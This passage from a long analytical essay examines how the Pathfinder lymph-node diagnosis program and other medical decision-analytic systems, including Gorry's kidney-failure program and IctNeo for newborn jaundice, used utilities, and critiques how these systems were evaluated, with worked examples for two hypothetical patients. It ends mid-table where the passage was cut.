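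In 1989, Heckerman and colleagues said they built the table because diseases differ greatly in seriousness. Three years later they reported that a table with only two values often led to much the same advice as the one that had taken 60 hours. These statements could both be true, because even the two-value table separates benign from malignant disease, and that distinction may be responsible for most of the improvement over the early versions. If so, most of Nathwani's 60 hours went into details that seldom affected the advice Pathfinder was allowed to give. But the team published no comparison of all three methods.

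In Pathfinder's own demonstration case, the program recommended looking for monocytoid cells when the two most probable diseases were early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of the follicles. Heckerman explains that the finding was useful because the absence of these cells would raise the probability of hyperplasia almost tenfold relative to early AIDS, while their presence would raise the probability of early AIDS more than a hundredfold relative to hyperplasia. But early AIDS is also in the program's benign group, since it is neither a lymphoma nor a cancer that has spread from elsewhere, so the crude table gives no value to telling the two diseases apart. Under that table, the program would have had a reason to recommend looking for monocytoid cells only if they could also help to distinguish a benign disease from a malignant one that was still possible.

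### Patients A and B look for a finding

The example of A and B can show when the advice on findings depends on the utilities. Missing Hodgkin's disease is a loss of 0.20 for both, and needless treatment is a loss of 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, so the treatment threshold is 0.048 for A and 0.167 for B. Without further observation, A accepts treatment, with an expected loss of 0.009, and B waits, with an expected loss of 0.020.

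Suppose the pathologist could look for two more findings, again with invented numbers. Finding f appears in 80% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 10% of those with mononucleosis. Finding g is less informative and appears in 60% and 30% of these groups, respectively. The next table gives the probability of Hodgkin's disease after each result, calculated with Bayes' theorem, and the best choice for each patient.

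| Result | Chance of this result | Probability of Hodgkin's afterwards | Best for A | Best for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f present | 0.17 | 0.471 | Treat | Treat |
| f absent | 0.83 | 0.024 | Wait | Wait |
| g present | 0.33 | 0.182 | Treat | Treat |
| g absent | 0.67 | 0.060 | Treat | Wait |

If the pathologist looks for f, both patients should accept treatment when it is present and wait when it is absent. Two mistakes are still possible. There is a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 probability that the patient has mononucleosis with f present and is treated needlessly, and a 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 probability that the patient has Hodgkin's disease with f absent and the cancer is missed.

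- For A, the expected loss is 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0049. Without f it was 0.009, so f is worth 0.0041.
- For B, the expected loss is 0.09 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0076. Without f it was 0.020, so f is worth 0.0124.

Checking for g is worth nothing to A, who should choose treatment whatever the result. It is worth 0.0012 to B, who should change from waiting to treatment if g is present.

A and B therefore agree that f is the better finding to look for, which is consistent with what the team reported. If f and g are independent once the disease is known, both patients can stop looking for findings after f, because whatever the result for f, no result for g would change the best choice for either of them.

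The recommendations for A and B differ if f is unavailable, for instance because the tissue is poorly stained. A's pathologist should stop at once, but B's should look for g unless observing it would be worse for B than a 1,200-micromort risk of death. The recommendations would also differ if observing f required a second operation with a risk of death of 8,000 in a million. The operation would be worthwhile for B, to whom knowing f is worth 12,400 micromorts, but not for A, to whom it is worth 4,100.

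The crude table leads to different advice than either patient's utilities do. It counts the two mistakes as equally bad, so its threshold is 0.5. The presence of f raises the probability of Hodgkin's disease only to 0.471, so mononucleosis remains the best diagnosis whether or not f is present, and observing f has no value. The same is true of g. A program that used the crude table would advise the pathologist to stop while there was still a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, even though observing f is valuable for both A and B. If f and g were both present, the probability would reach 0.64, enough to change the diagnosis, but a program that looks only one step ahead evaluates each feature separately.

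### When the ranking reverses

Two other findings show that patients can disagree about what to look for first. Finding h appears in 50% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and only 1% of those with mononucleosis, so its presence is strong evidence of Hodgkin's disease, but its absence is only weak evidence against it. Finding k appears in 98% of patients with Hodgkin's disease and 50% of those with mononucleosis, so its absence almost rules out Hodgkin's disease, but its presence is only weak evidence for it.

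| Finding | Value to A | Value to B | Value under the crude table |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.0041 | 0.0124 | 0 |
| g | 0 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| h | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.0410 |
| k | 0.0041 | 0.0016 | 0 |

A's best choice is treatment unless evidence makes Hodgkin's disease very unlikely, so A benefits from k, which can rule the disease out. B's best choice is to wait unless evidence makes the disease more likely, so B benefits more from h, which can nearly confirm it. The crude table also ranks h above k, so a program that used it for A would recommend h, which is worth nothing to A, and ignore k.

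Such a mismatch can cause a large loss. Suppose that h and k are the only findings left, that they are independent once the disease is known, and that both are inexpensive to observe. A program that used A's utilities to advise B's pathologist would recommend k. If k were present, the program would suggest stopping, because no result for h could change what is best for A. B would gain about 0.0016 from this advice instead of the 0.0096 that h offers. The difference, 0.008, is half of what B would lose by following the treatment advice that suits A. Advice on findings can therefore depend on the utilities nearly as much as a diagnosis does, and withholding the diagnosis would not protect B from this loss.

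The example also suggests a better explanation than the team's for why their two versions often agreed. Whatever its result, f moves the probability of Hodgkin's disease past both patients' thresholds, to well above 0.167 or well below 0.048, so it is useful to both. A finding that is strong in both directions will rank highly for almost any patient. The utilities matter more when the remaining findings are weak or are strong in only one direction. In those cases, adding more ingredients to the calculation, as the team suggested, doesn't make the utilities less important. How often Pathfinder's recommendations were insensitive to the utilities would then depend on how many of its 130 or so findings resemble f. That number is particular to lymph nodes and could be different in another area of medicine.

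### How strong the evidence is

Heckerman and colleagues say that the two versions' recommendations were "often" similar, but not how often, in how many cases, or what they counted as similar. In the demonstration case, Pathfinder listed four findings to look for. Two such lists might contain the same four findings in a different order, or share only two of them, and a pathologist who looked only for the first finding might look for a different one depending on the version. Elsewhere in the paper, they say without qualification that the program's advice on findings is not sensitive to patients' utilities, which is a stronger claim than the study supports.

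It also compared Nathwani's table with the crude one rather than with another patient's. The team could reply that the crude table is a harder test, because it is further from Nathwani's preferences than any real patient's would be. If even that table usually led to the same advice, two patients with realistic preferences should agree more often still. This is a fair argument about the typical case, but frequent agreement could also mean that a finding like f was available in most of the cases, and we can't learn anything from those cases about the ones where patients differ.

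Heckerman's 1991 book repeats in one sentence, without a fuller analysis, that the advice on findings is not sensitive to the utilities. An appendix describes the method that would have tested this properly, varying the utilities over wide ranges to see whether the recommendation changes. The chapter on evaluating Pathfinder proposes a sensitivity study of the probabilities, not the utilities.

Keung-Chi Ng, who had worked on Pathfinder, carried out a study of this kind with Bruce Abramson, altering the program's probabilities and measuring the effect on its performance. Their follow-up, *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (1991), left probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 unchanged and altered those near 0 or 1 by less than those near the middle. Slight changes made this way had little effect. This is reassuring about Nathwani's 14,000 probabilities, since no expert could give them all precisely.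 It doesn't bear on the utilities, where the difference was not slight: A's and B's dislike of needless treatment differed fourfold. Researchers have since developed formal methods for examining both kinds of number. A thesis by Coupe, for example, covers the sensitivity of influence diagrams to their probabilities and utilities.

The team could have run a better test of how far one patient's utilities can stand in for another's. They already had 53 real cases for their accuracy trial and a way of measuring, in micromorts, how much a patient loses from a wrong diagnosis. They could have asked a few people other than Nathwani for the most important utilities, rerun the cases with each person's table, and counted how often the first recommended finding changed and how often the program advised stopping at a different point. Micromorts would have shown how much the differences mattered. Each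 new table meant many hours of questions, but the team had found that the advice on findings could hold up with a crude table, so approximate answers might have been enough.

### How advice on findings can affect the diagnosis

Pathfinder calculates its probabilities from the findings that the pathologist reports, so its advice on what to look for can also change those probabilities. If f is unavailable and the program uses A's utilities, the pathologist stops and reports a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. If it uses B's, the pathologist looks for g and reports either 0.18 or 0.06. Each report is correct given what the pathologist saw. But B's doctors would decide differently at 0.18 than at 0.1, and they wouldn't know that the number they received depended on which utilities the program used.

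The utilities matter more when pathologists follow the program's advice closely. In the accuracy trial, the pathologist who entered the findings could see both versions' recommendations when she was unsure what to report next. Heckerman says that in most cases she stopped when neither version had anything more to recommend. But in several cases she ignored further recommendations because she thought they would make little difference, and in several others she reported findings that neither version had suggested. She had recently trained under Nathwani in diagnosing blood and lymph-node diseases, so she was better placed to disagree with the program than the general pathologists it was meant for. A less experienced pathologist would have more reason to stop when the program had nothing left to suggest, and so would depend more on the utilities behind its advice.

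## How Pathfinder was tested and who judged it

Heckerman and Nathwani published their trial of Pathfinder's accuracy in a journal in 1992. They ran it to find out whether a more elaborate set of probabilities was worth the extra work. Nathwani, a pathologist, had supplied both the probabilities and the utilities, and he also judged the results.

### Two versions and 53 cases

The trial compared two versions of the program that used the same table of utilities. Pathfinder 1 makes the same independence assumption as the simple-Bayes programs, which is false for lymph nodes. In some diseases, for example, tissue crowded with follicles is much more likely to have damaged sinuses, the channels through which lymph drains. Pathfinder 2 uses a Bayesian network that includes such dependencies. It needs 74,854 probabilities instead of 16,620, but Heckerman found how to calculate most of them from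 the others, so Nathwani supplied fewer than for Pathfinder 1. Building Pathfinder 2 took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for Pathfinder 1.

The team took cases in sequence from a library of lymph nodes that community pathologists had sent to Nathwani for his opinion. Such cases are likely to be at least as hard as those a general pathologist would use a computer to diagnose. The team kept badly stained or cut sections and left out only cases without slides or lymph-node tissue. They chose more than 100 cases but had time for only the first 53.

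Doyen Nguyen, the pathologist who had trained under Nathwani, examined the slides and entered what she saw into both versions. For each case, Nathwani received her list of findings and the two sets of disease probabilities, unlabeled and in random order. He rated each set from 0 to 10 on the question "how accurately does the distribution reflect your beliefs?" Pathfinder 1 averaged 7.99 and Pathfinder 2 averaged 8.94. If the versions were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 1,000.

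Heckerman looked for the causes in the 15 cases where the two ratings differed by more than 1.5 points. Pathfinder 2 had the higher rating in 12 of them. In three of the 12, Nguyen had reported findings that depend on each other, which Pathfinder 1 counted as separate pieces of evidence. In five others, the network had helped Nathwani give better probabilities. For example, he found it easier to judge the colour of the large cells once he could specify the kind of cell.

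In two cases, Pathfinder 2 did better because Nathwani had changed his mind. For Pathfinder 1, he had said that clusters of a certain immune cell never occur in most of the diseases. During an earlier test of the program, he saw small numbers of them where he hadn't expected any, and he watched for them in his daily work over the following year. He then gave Pathfinder 2 different probabilities. Pathfinder 1's rating was lower partly because it used his old opinions and he judged it by his new ones.

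### Inferential loss

Nobody can judge from a gap of about one point on a ten-point scale whether 40 extra hours of work were worthwhile. Heckerman and Nathwani therefore also measured inferential loss, the expected utility a patient loses by receiving Pathfinder's diagnosis instead of a reference diagnosis.

The reference also came from Nathwani. For each case, he read Nguyen's list of findings without looking at the slides and gave his own probability for each disease. The team used the table of utilities to find the best diagnosis on his probabilities and the best diagnosis on Pathfinder's. They then calculated the expected utility of each diagnosis, using his probabilities for both, and took the difference:

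inferential loss = expected utility of the reference diagnosis − expected utility of Pathfinder's diagnosis

The loss is never negative, because the reference diagnosis is by definition the one with the highest expected utility under the reference probabilities. It is zero whenever the two diagnoses have the same expected utility, even if the probabilities behind them are very different.

Patient A from the earlier example rates missing Hodgkin's disease as a loss of 0.20 and needless treatment as a loss of 0.01, and the doctors treat whatever disease the pathologist names. Suppose that Pathfinder assigns Hodgkin's disease a probability of 0.03, the reference assigns it 0.10, and both assign the rest to mononucleosis.

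| | On Pathfinder's probabilities | On the reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the diagnosis is Hodgkin's disease | 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097 | 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0090 |
| Expected loss if the diagnosis is mononucleosis | 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0060 | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0200 |
| Best diagnosis | Mononucleosis | Hodgkin's disease |

Pathfinder diagnoses mononucleosis. Under the reference probabilities, that diagnosis gives A an expected loss of 0.0200, compared with 0.0090 for the reference diagnosis. The inferential loss is the difference, 0.0110, or 11,000 micromorts.

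For patient B, who dreads needless treatment more and has a treatment threshold of 0.167, mononucleosis is the best diagnosis at both 0.03 and 0.10, so the inferential loss is zero. The program, its probabilities and the reference are the same for both patients, yet the result is a grave mistake for A and perfect for B by this measure. Heckerman and Nathwani acknowledge that the losses are meaningful to an individual only to the degree that the utilities used in the trial match that individual's own.

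### Three patients and $6,000

| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating (standard deviation) | 7.99 (2.32) | 8.94 (1.51) |
| Cases with the reference diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average inferential loss (standard deviation) | 340 micromorts (1,684) | 16 micromorts (104) |
| Largest loss in one case | 11,358 micromorts | 752 micromorts |

The standard deviation, which measures how widely the cases spread around the average, is five or six times the average here. Most cases had no loss and a few had a large one. Pathfinder 1 lost 11,358 micromorts in one case and 3,269 in each of two others, and these three patients account for 99% of its total. In the other 50 cases, it lost a total of 123 micromorts, while Pathfinder 2 lost 829. Pathfinder 2's advantage therefore came entirely from avoiding three mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer it, since patients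 should fear rare, serious mistakes most, but three patients are too few to show how large the advantage is.

Heckerman and Nathwani's test of statistical significance reflects this. Exactly one of the two versions had a loss in nine cases, and in the other cases neither did. If the versions were equally good, each loss would be as likely to fall to one as to the other, like a coin toss. Nine coins can fall in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and in 43 of them Pathfinder 1 would trail by at least as much as it did in the trial. That is about 8%, the level they report. Researchers usually ask for 5% or less.

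Nathwani's ratings did not always match the losses. In one case, he rated Pathfinder 1's probabilities at 1 and Pathfinder 2's at 10, but neither version had any loss. In another, he gave Pathfinder 1 an 8.5 even though its diagnosis carried a loss of 3,269 micromorts. In a third, he rated Pathfinder 2 at 8 and Pathfinder 1 at 4, but Pathfinder 2 had a loss of 752 micromorts and Pathfinder 1 had none. Heckerman and Nathwani explain that experts have their integrity at stake and so react strongly to errors whether or not the errors matter to the patient. Their explanation fits the first case but not the second, where Nathwani hardly marked down an error that was serious by his own utilities.

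The team used the losses to estimate the improvement's value in dollars. Pathfinder 2 reduced the average loss from 340 to 16 micromorts per patient, a saving of 324. At Nathwani's rate of $20 per micromort, that is worth $6,480, which the team gives as approximately $6,000. They valued their own time at a combined $400 an hour, so the 40 extra hours cost $16,000. The savings would cover that after three patients, or after seven if the 60 hours spent on the utilities are included.

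This conclusion depends little on Nathwani's high value of life and much more on whether the saving of 324 micromorts is real. At $1.60 per micromort, the bottom of the range that the Administrative Conference of the United States took from reviews of the research, the saving would be about $520 per patient, and the 40 hours would pay for themselves after 31 patients. About 200 pathologists were using the commercial version, so that would not have taken long.

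### Why the expert was also the reference

Nathwani supplied Pathfinder's probabilities and utilities, and also the reference probabilities, so a low inferential loss means that Pathfinder agreed with him, as measured by his own utilities. If he wrongly believed that a disease never produces a certain finding, the mistake would appear in both Pathfinder's probabilities and his reference probabilities, and the loss would be zero. He made this kind of mistake about the immune cells and discovered it only because he saw the cells himself.

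Heckerman and Nathwani considered using the patient's true disease as the reference instead. Pathologists can usually establish it with expensive laboratory tests or by following the illness over time. Heckerman and Nathwani had two objections, one of which was that a good judgment can have a bad outcome. If the findings justify a 0.7 chance of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.3 chance of mononucleosis, and the patient turns out to have mononucleosis, a program that gave exactly those probabilities will look worse than one that overrated mononucleosis. They considered this a minor problem because such accidents even out over many cases.

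The team's more serious objection to using the true disease as the reference concerned the findings that pathologists report. An expert usually recognises the disease on a slide at once and then lists mostly the findings that confirm it, so any version of the program does well with the list. A general pathologist misses some findings and mistakes others, and it would be unfair to blame the program for a wrong diagnosis based on a wrong list. The team had tried using the true disease as the reference in a separate study, and errors in the lists completely hid the difference between the two versions of the program.

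This is a good reason for using Nathwani's judgment to compare two sets of probabilities, but it weakens the claim about the value to patients. A patient cares whether the diagnosis is right, and a general pathologist will make errors in the list in practice too. If those errors hide the difference between the versions, a patient may gain much less than $6,000 from the better one. The paper mentions two further simplifying assumptions, that a pathologist would never alter Pathfinder's diagnosis and that a reference diagnosis was always available to the patient. The trial also scored a diagnosis that Pathfinder calculated but didn't show its users.

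### Was Pathfinder as good as Nathwani?

Heckerman and Nathwani also compared Pathfinder 2 with Nathwani himself and concluded that they had "strong evidence" that its accuracy was at least as good as his. Nathwani's loss was zero in every case because he was the reference. Pathfinder 2's loss of 16 micromorts was not statistically significantly different from his (p = 0.125).

The test could hardly have found a significant difference, because Pathfinder 2 had a loss in only three cases. The chance that three coin tosses would all go against it is ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125, so the significance level would have been 0.125 even if Pathfinder 2 had lost 100,000 micromorts in each case. It would have needed losses in at least five cases to bring the level below 5%.

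Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, especially when serious errors are rare. If Pathfinder 2 made an error with a loss of 11,358 micromorts, the largest in the trial, in one case out of 20, its average loss would be at least 568 micromorts, more than Pathfinder 1's. Even so, it would have about a 7% chance of making no such error in 53 cases (0.95⁵³ ≈ 0.066). Showing that the program was as good as the expert would have required deciding beforehand how large a loss was acceptable and then testing enough cases to rule out anything larger.

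They rightly point out that the trial could never have shown Pathfinder beating the expert, since every disagreement counted against the program. In some of the three cases, Pathfinder may have been right and Nathwani wrong. But the same design hid any mistake that both of them made, and the two were likely to make the same mistakes because Pathfinder's knowledge came from him. The trial therefore can't show whether the program was better or worse than Nathwani at finding the true disease. It does show that Pathfinder 2 nearly always reached the diagnosis he would have reached from the same findings.

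### The earlier comparison of three methods

Heckerman had first used inferential loss in his 1988 paper, to compare three ways of combining evidence: simple Bayes, the odds-likelihood method, which resembled the way MYCIN combined its certainty factors, and a rough version of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability. Pathfinder had originally used the third method. The team once replaced it with simple Bayes without telling Nathwani, who ran a few cases and exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

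For the formal comparison, Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from Nathwani's library, with no diagnosis repeated. He chose cases more than four months old so that Nathwani would be less likely to remember them, a precaution that he and Nathwani don't report for the later trial. Nguyen, then a resident, entered every notable finding without seeing the program's recommendations. Heckerman dropped two cases in which Nathwani found Nguyen's lists of findings confusing and two of the methods ruled out every disease. He gave more weight to common diseases than to rare ones.

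| Method | Average rating by Nathwani (0–10) | Cases with the reference diagnosis | Average inferential loss (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Dempster–Shafer (rough version) | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

The loss for the Dempster–Shafer version was about 10,000 micromorts larger than for simple Bayes, equivalent to an extra 1-in-100 risk of death. One likely reason is that this version couldn't lower its belief in a disease when a finding ruled the disease out. Nathwani rated simple Bayes above the odds-likelihood method, but the patients' expected utility was the same with either.

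Heckerman also checked whether Nathwani's reference probabilities were stable. Nathwani gave them once before seeing the three methods' results and again afterwards, and the difference amounted to only 84 micromorts. His judgments were therefore consistent, but this is not evidence that they were accurate.

The 1988 paper also measured how much the utilities improved the diagnosis. The losses in the table are for programs that named the most probable disease. When Heckerman had the simple-Bayes program choose the diagnosis with the highest expected utility, the loss fell from 831 to 811 micromorts. This saving of 20 micromorts is about the value Nathwani then placed on avoiding two unnecessary courses of antibiotics. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability fell on diseases with the same treatment and outlook, so the utilities could make little difference to the choice of diagnosis.

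This seems to conflict with the team's later report that the diagnosis was somewhat sensitive to the utilities. Both results could be true if the utilities matter mainly when the evidence is incomplete, because in 1988 Nguyen had entered every notable finding. As part of his explanation, Heckerman also noted that Nathwani's utilities seldom made an improbable disease the best diagnosis. Other patients' utilities might do so more often. For patient A, whose treatment threshold is 0.048, a 5% chance of Hodgkin's disease would justify treatment. Heckerman warned that the differences between the methods might be "highly dependent" on Nathwani's assessments.

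### Tests against other diagnoses

Other tests didn't rely on Nathwani's reading of a list for the correct diagnosis. Ng and Abramson ran 60 "classic" cases with known diagnoses before they began altering the probabilities. Pathfinder gave the known disease the highest probability in 59 of them (98.3%), but in only 88.3% when they replaced Nathwani's estimates of how common each disease is with equal probabilities. However, classic cases are the easiest to recognise, and the team had already adjusted some of the probabilities after the program misdiagnosed several test cases. If any of those were among the 60, the score is too high.

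A harder test was whether Pathfinder helped the pathologists it was meant for. In *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology*, Nathwani and colleagues (1997) gave 19 pathologists slides from 30 lymph nodes on which two experts had agreed a diagnosis. Ten pathologists used Pathfinder for the first 15 slides while the other nine worked without it, and the groups swapped for the remaining 15. Overall, the pathologists were right 40% of the time with Pathfinder and 32% without it, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 times in 100.

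| Group | First 15 slides | Remaining 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pathologists | 35% correct with Pathfinder | 37% correct without |
| 9 pathologists | 27% correct without Pathfinder | 44% correct with it |

The rise from 27% to 44% overstates Pathfinder's benefit, because the other group also improved slightly on the remaining slides, after it stopped using Pathfinder. Perhaps those slides were easier, or the pathologists had benefited from practice and from the training before each test. A better comparison uses the same slides for both methods. On that basis, Pathfinder's users were ahead by 8 percentage points in the first test and 7 in the second. The true benefit could be somewhat larger if the group that used Pathfinder first learned something from it that still helped them later.

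Even with the program, the pathologists were wrong 60% of the time, whereas Pathfinder 2 had matched the reference in 94% of the 1992 cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the slides and measures differed, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty lies in seeing the findings correctly, which the pathologists had to do themselves. The 1997 results support this, since Pathfinder reasoned significantly better than the pathologists did from the same list of findings. It could also warn them when they had reported a combination that fits no disease, and they made fewer such errors after using it.

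Counting correct diagnoses, as Ng and Abramson and the 1997 trial did, treats all mistakes as equally bad. A pathologist who confused two lymphomas with the same treatment scored no better than one who mistook a lymphoma for an infection. These tests relied least on Nathwani's judgment, but they ignored utilities. The tests that included utilities relied on him for the utilities and everything else.

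### Is diagnosis a decision?

Nguyen, who had entered the findings in both of Heckerman's tests, later became a critic of the approach, as did Larry Diamond, whom Heckerman and Nathwani thank for assisting with the 1992 evaluation. In *Are Normative Expert Systems Appropriate for Diagnostic Pathology?* (1995), Diamond, Nguyen and colleagues argue that diagnosis is problem solving, not decision making. They consider probabilities useful for choosing a treatment but less suited to identifying the disease. They add that Bayesian systems typically put the correct diagnosis first in only 60% to 70% of cases, partly because they don't represent and use knowledge as an expert does.

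The critics are right that a patient's dislike of chemotherapy has no bearing on which disease the patient has. If more tests can settle the diagnosis, utilities only help decide whether those tests are worth doing. But if two diseases are still possible when the evidence runs out, naming one of them in the report is a decision. The Pathfinder team's practice of showing probabilities and leaving the diagnosis to the pathologist partly answers the objection.

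The figure of 60% to 70% is a criticism of Bayesian reasoning only if another method does better with the same information. If the findings in a case justify only a 0.65 probability for the leading disease, even a program that reasons perfectly will be wrong in about 35% of such cases.

In 1995, Nguyen, Diamond and three colleagues compared the Kiel edition of Intellipath with a program called "Professor Amadeus", which matches findings to defined diagnostic patterns instead of calculating probabilities. Three pathologists with different levels of experience tested both programs on 57 lymph-node biopsies. Intellipath was correct in 63.2% to 71.9% of cases, depending on the pathologist, and Professor Amadeus in 93% to 96.5%.

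The gap is very large, but the testers weren't neutral. Nguyen and Diamond had almost certainly built the winner, Professor Amadeus. A year earlier, they had presented their own "multiparameter" decision-support system for lymph-node pathology, and in the comparison they credited Professor Amadeus's success partly to its multiparameter approach. Nathwani had similarly tested the program that contained his own knowledge. Nguyen and Diamond also credited Professor Amadeus's success to fewer errors in its knowledge base and better handling of the information entered into it. Correcting errors in a knowledge base would improve a Bayesian program too, so the result doesn't show that probabilities caused Intellipath's poorer performance.

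### The question for patients

No trial tested whether patients endorsed the utilities. The National Cancer Institute grant that helped pay for the 1992 evaluation, listed in the grants database Grantome, proposed a trial at several centres to test whether the program could assist pathologists with difficult lymph nodes. The published trials measured agreement with Nathwani or with a known diagnosis, and patients supplied only tissue for them.

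A small study could have begun to test whether patients shared Nathwani's preferences. The team could have taken a few of his trade-offs, such as his judgment that two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics are as bad as a 5-in-a-million risk of death, and asked people who had recently had a lymph node removed whether they agreed. Pathfinder 2 matched the reference in 50 cases, which shows that its diagnoses would have suited Nathwani if he had been the patient, but nobody asked whether they would have suited the 50 actual patients.

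## Treatment systems and who supplied their utilities

Pathfinder's team could withhold the diagnosis and have the program show only probabilities, but a program that recommends treatment needs somebody's utilities to weigh the harm of treating a patient against the harm of not treating. Four teams that built such programs got their utilities from very different sources. One questioned a kidney specialist, and another questioned hospital doctors and some parents. A third used published studies and the price a health service will pay for a year of healthy life. The fourth valued years of life in dollars and subtracted a charge for harm to people who weren't yet ill.

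### A kidney specialist and a series of lotteries

In the late 1960s, G. Anthony Gorry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a diagnostic program that kept its medical knowledge separate from its method of reasoning. He could move it to a new area of medicine by replacing the diseases, probabilities and utilities. He tried it on bone tumours and congenital heart disease, where it diagnosed about as well as experts. But Gorry (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, considered neither area a satisfactory test, because the examinations were so cheap that it hardly mattered how many a doctor requested or in what order. He also had no doctors available to define the treatments and their consequences, so the program only diagnosed.

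Acute kidney failure, a sudden loss of kidney function, was a harder problem. It can be life-threatening, and some of the tests can make it worse if doctors misuse them. The program covered fifteen diseases that can cause it. At each stage, the program recommended a treatment or a test, and judged each test by its net value of information, as Pathfinder later judged findings.

Gorry took every probability from an expert's opinion, not from hospital records, and the utilities from a kidney specialist. In each question, the specialist chose between a certain outcome, such as curing the patient with a particular operation, and a lottery between two known events with known probabilities p and 1 − p. This method is the standard gamble, except that the lottery need not involve full health or death.

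The utility of a test was a single number that combined its pain, its risk to the patient, its price and the time of the skilled person who performed it, so it mixed burdens on the patient with burdens on the hospital. Gorry called the utilities "the subjective preferences of an expert" and didn't present them as a patient's. Nathwani, by contrast, had to assess Pathfinder's utilities as if he were ill.

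Betaque and Gorry (1971) reported in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* that the program made the same decisions as expert clinicians in about 90% of cases. A year later, Gorry put the figure at over 90%.

### Two specialists, two sets of numbers

Gorry also ran the program with the judgments of two different experts. With either expert's judgments, the program's decisions were closer to that expert's than the other expert's were. In an invented example, the program using the first expert's judgments might agree with that expert in 92 of 100 cases, while the second expert might agree with the first in only 85 of them.

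The program predicted a particular specialist's decisions better than a colleague of equal standing did, which is good evidence that the method worked as Gorry intended. It also means that some of the disagreement between the specialists was systematic. If they had differed only through lapses of attention, a program built from one specialist's general judgments could not have done this.

The same result is less reassuring for a patient, because the treatment a program recommends can depend on which specialist its builder happened to question. How much this should worry the patient depends on whether the specialists differed in their probabilities, their utilities or both, and Gorry's comparison doesn't show which, because he changed the two together. Enough cases could settle a disagreement about probabilities, but not one about how bad a risky operation is compared with a long illness,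 and neither specialist would have had a special claim to decide that for the patient.

Gorry could have separated the effects of the probabilities and the utilities by running the kidney program with the first specialist's probabilities and the second's utilities, and then the other way round. If the decisions had changed mainly when he swapped the utilities, the results would have been early evidence that it matters who supplies them.

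### Gorry's doubts

Gorry wrote that the evaluations of his own program were "strongly biased in favor of the program". It had to consider only a few rigidly defined diseases and a limited set of tests and treatments, so it could do well by searching through the possibilities. Experts used other methods, which could also handle the greater complexity of real patients.

One of the program's failures involved a patient with acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's filters and a common cause of acute kidney failure. Patients with this disease seldom have severe high blood pressure, but this one did. The program made the right diagnosis and chose the same treatment for it as the physicians. The physicians also recommended treating the high blood pressure, which the program ignored.

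Another problem involved blood in the urine, an important clue in kidney failure. Patients with a bladder catheter generally have blood in the urine whatever their disease, so for them it is a much weaker clue. Gorry could have corrected each of these faults easily, but he doubted that the program would be of practical use until he had made a great many such corrections.

Gorry then spent several months studying what two leading kidney specialists knew. They relied on many facts and rules of thumb, such as which disease to suspect when one finding is present and another absent. They could state only part of this knowledge in advance, and they supplied much of the rest when he or the program made a mistake. His program could not represent such rules, so to add one he had to rewrite the program or adjust the probabilities and utilities until it reached the conclusion the specialist would have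 reached directly.

When a builder adjusts a utility to make the program give the right answer, the utility becomes a setting that makes the program imitate a doctor, and it no longer records how bad anyone thinks an outcome is. The program may then give strange advice about a patient for whom the builder hasn't tested it.

Gorry concluded that decision analysis is useful for a small, well-defined choice between actions, but that it "cannot be the sole basis" of a program for a field like kidney disease. He began a new program that accepted if–then statements from experts, but he and William Schwartz still defended decision analysis a year later. The earlier program went wrong in the high blood pressure case because nobody had given it a treatment for blood pressure or a utility for leaving it untreated, so the case isn't evidence against maximising expected utility. Gorry objected to the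 labour of making a decision-analytic model complete, and the builders of later systems had to either do that work or choose a much narrower problem.

### IctNeo: three doctors and the parents

IctNeo is a program for managing jaundice in newborn babies. Many babies turn yellow in their first days because the liver can't yet clear bilirubin, which forms when red blood cells break down. Small rises are harmless, but very high levels can damage the brain. Doctors can watch the baby, shine special lights on the skin to break down the bilirubin, or replace the baby's blood in an exchange transfusion, which is risky. Bielza, Gómez-Olmedo and colleagues (1998) say in *IctNeo system for jaundice management* that there was no consensus about when to begin each treatment. They built the program with the Gregorio Marañón hospital in Madrid, whose doctors wanted it to take account of parents' preferences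 as well as their own.

Even this one condition took an influence diagram with 56 uncertain variables and six decisions. Bielza, Gómez and colleagues (2000), in *Structural, elicitation and computational issues faced when solving complex decision making problems*, describe a utility function with six parts, in four groups:

- the cost of care
- separation, meaning the parents' inconvenience in visiting every day and the interruption of their bonding with the baby
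- the risks of a hospital stay, such as infection
- injury, from the treatment or from the bilirubin

Doctors helped to define the scales for every part except cost, and parents helped with the two parts on separation. The team then questioned three neonatologists (doctors who specialise in newborn babies) together, over several sessions, to work out how the parts combine. The doctors found one set of comparisons too complicated to answer, so the team switched to a simpler test using pairs of 50–50 lotteries. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy later wrote in *Modeling challenges with influence diagrams* (2010) that building a utility model is at least as hard as building a probability model.

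To find the weight of a group, the team asked the doctors to picture a baby with an average result on that group and the worst result on everything else. The doctors then gave the probability p at which a lottery would be equally good, where the lottery offered the best result on everything with probability p and the worst on everything otherwise. Dividing p by the utility of the average result gave the weight. The answers led to a multiplicative function, which can be written as

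1 + k × u = (1 + k w₁u₁) × (1 + k w₂u₂) × (1 + k w₃u₃) × (1 + k w₄u₄)

u is the overall utility, u₁ to u₄ are the utilities of the four groups (each from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best), w₁ to w₄ are their weights, and k is 6.329. Because the formula multiplies the groups' terms, a bad result in one group can lower the overall utility. The last column of this table follows from the formula and the published weights.

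| Group | Weight | Utility lost if only this group is at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.109 | 0.47 |
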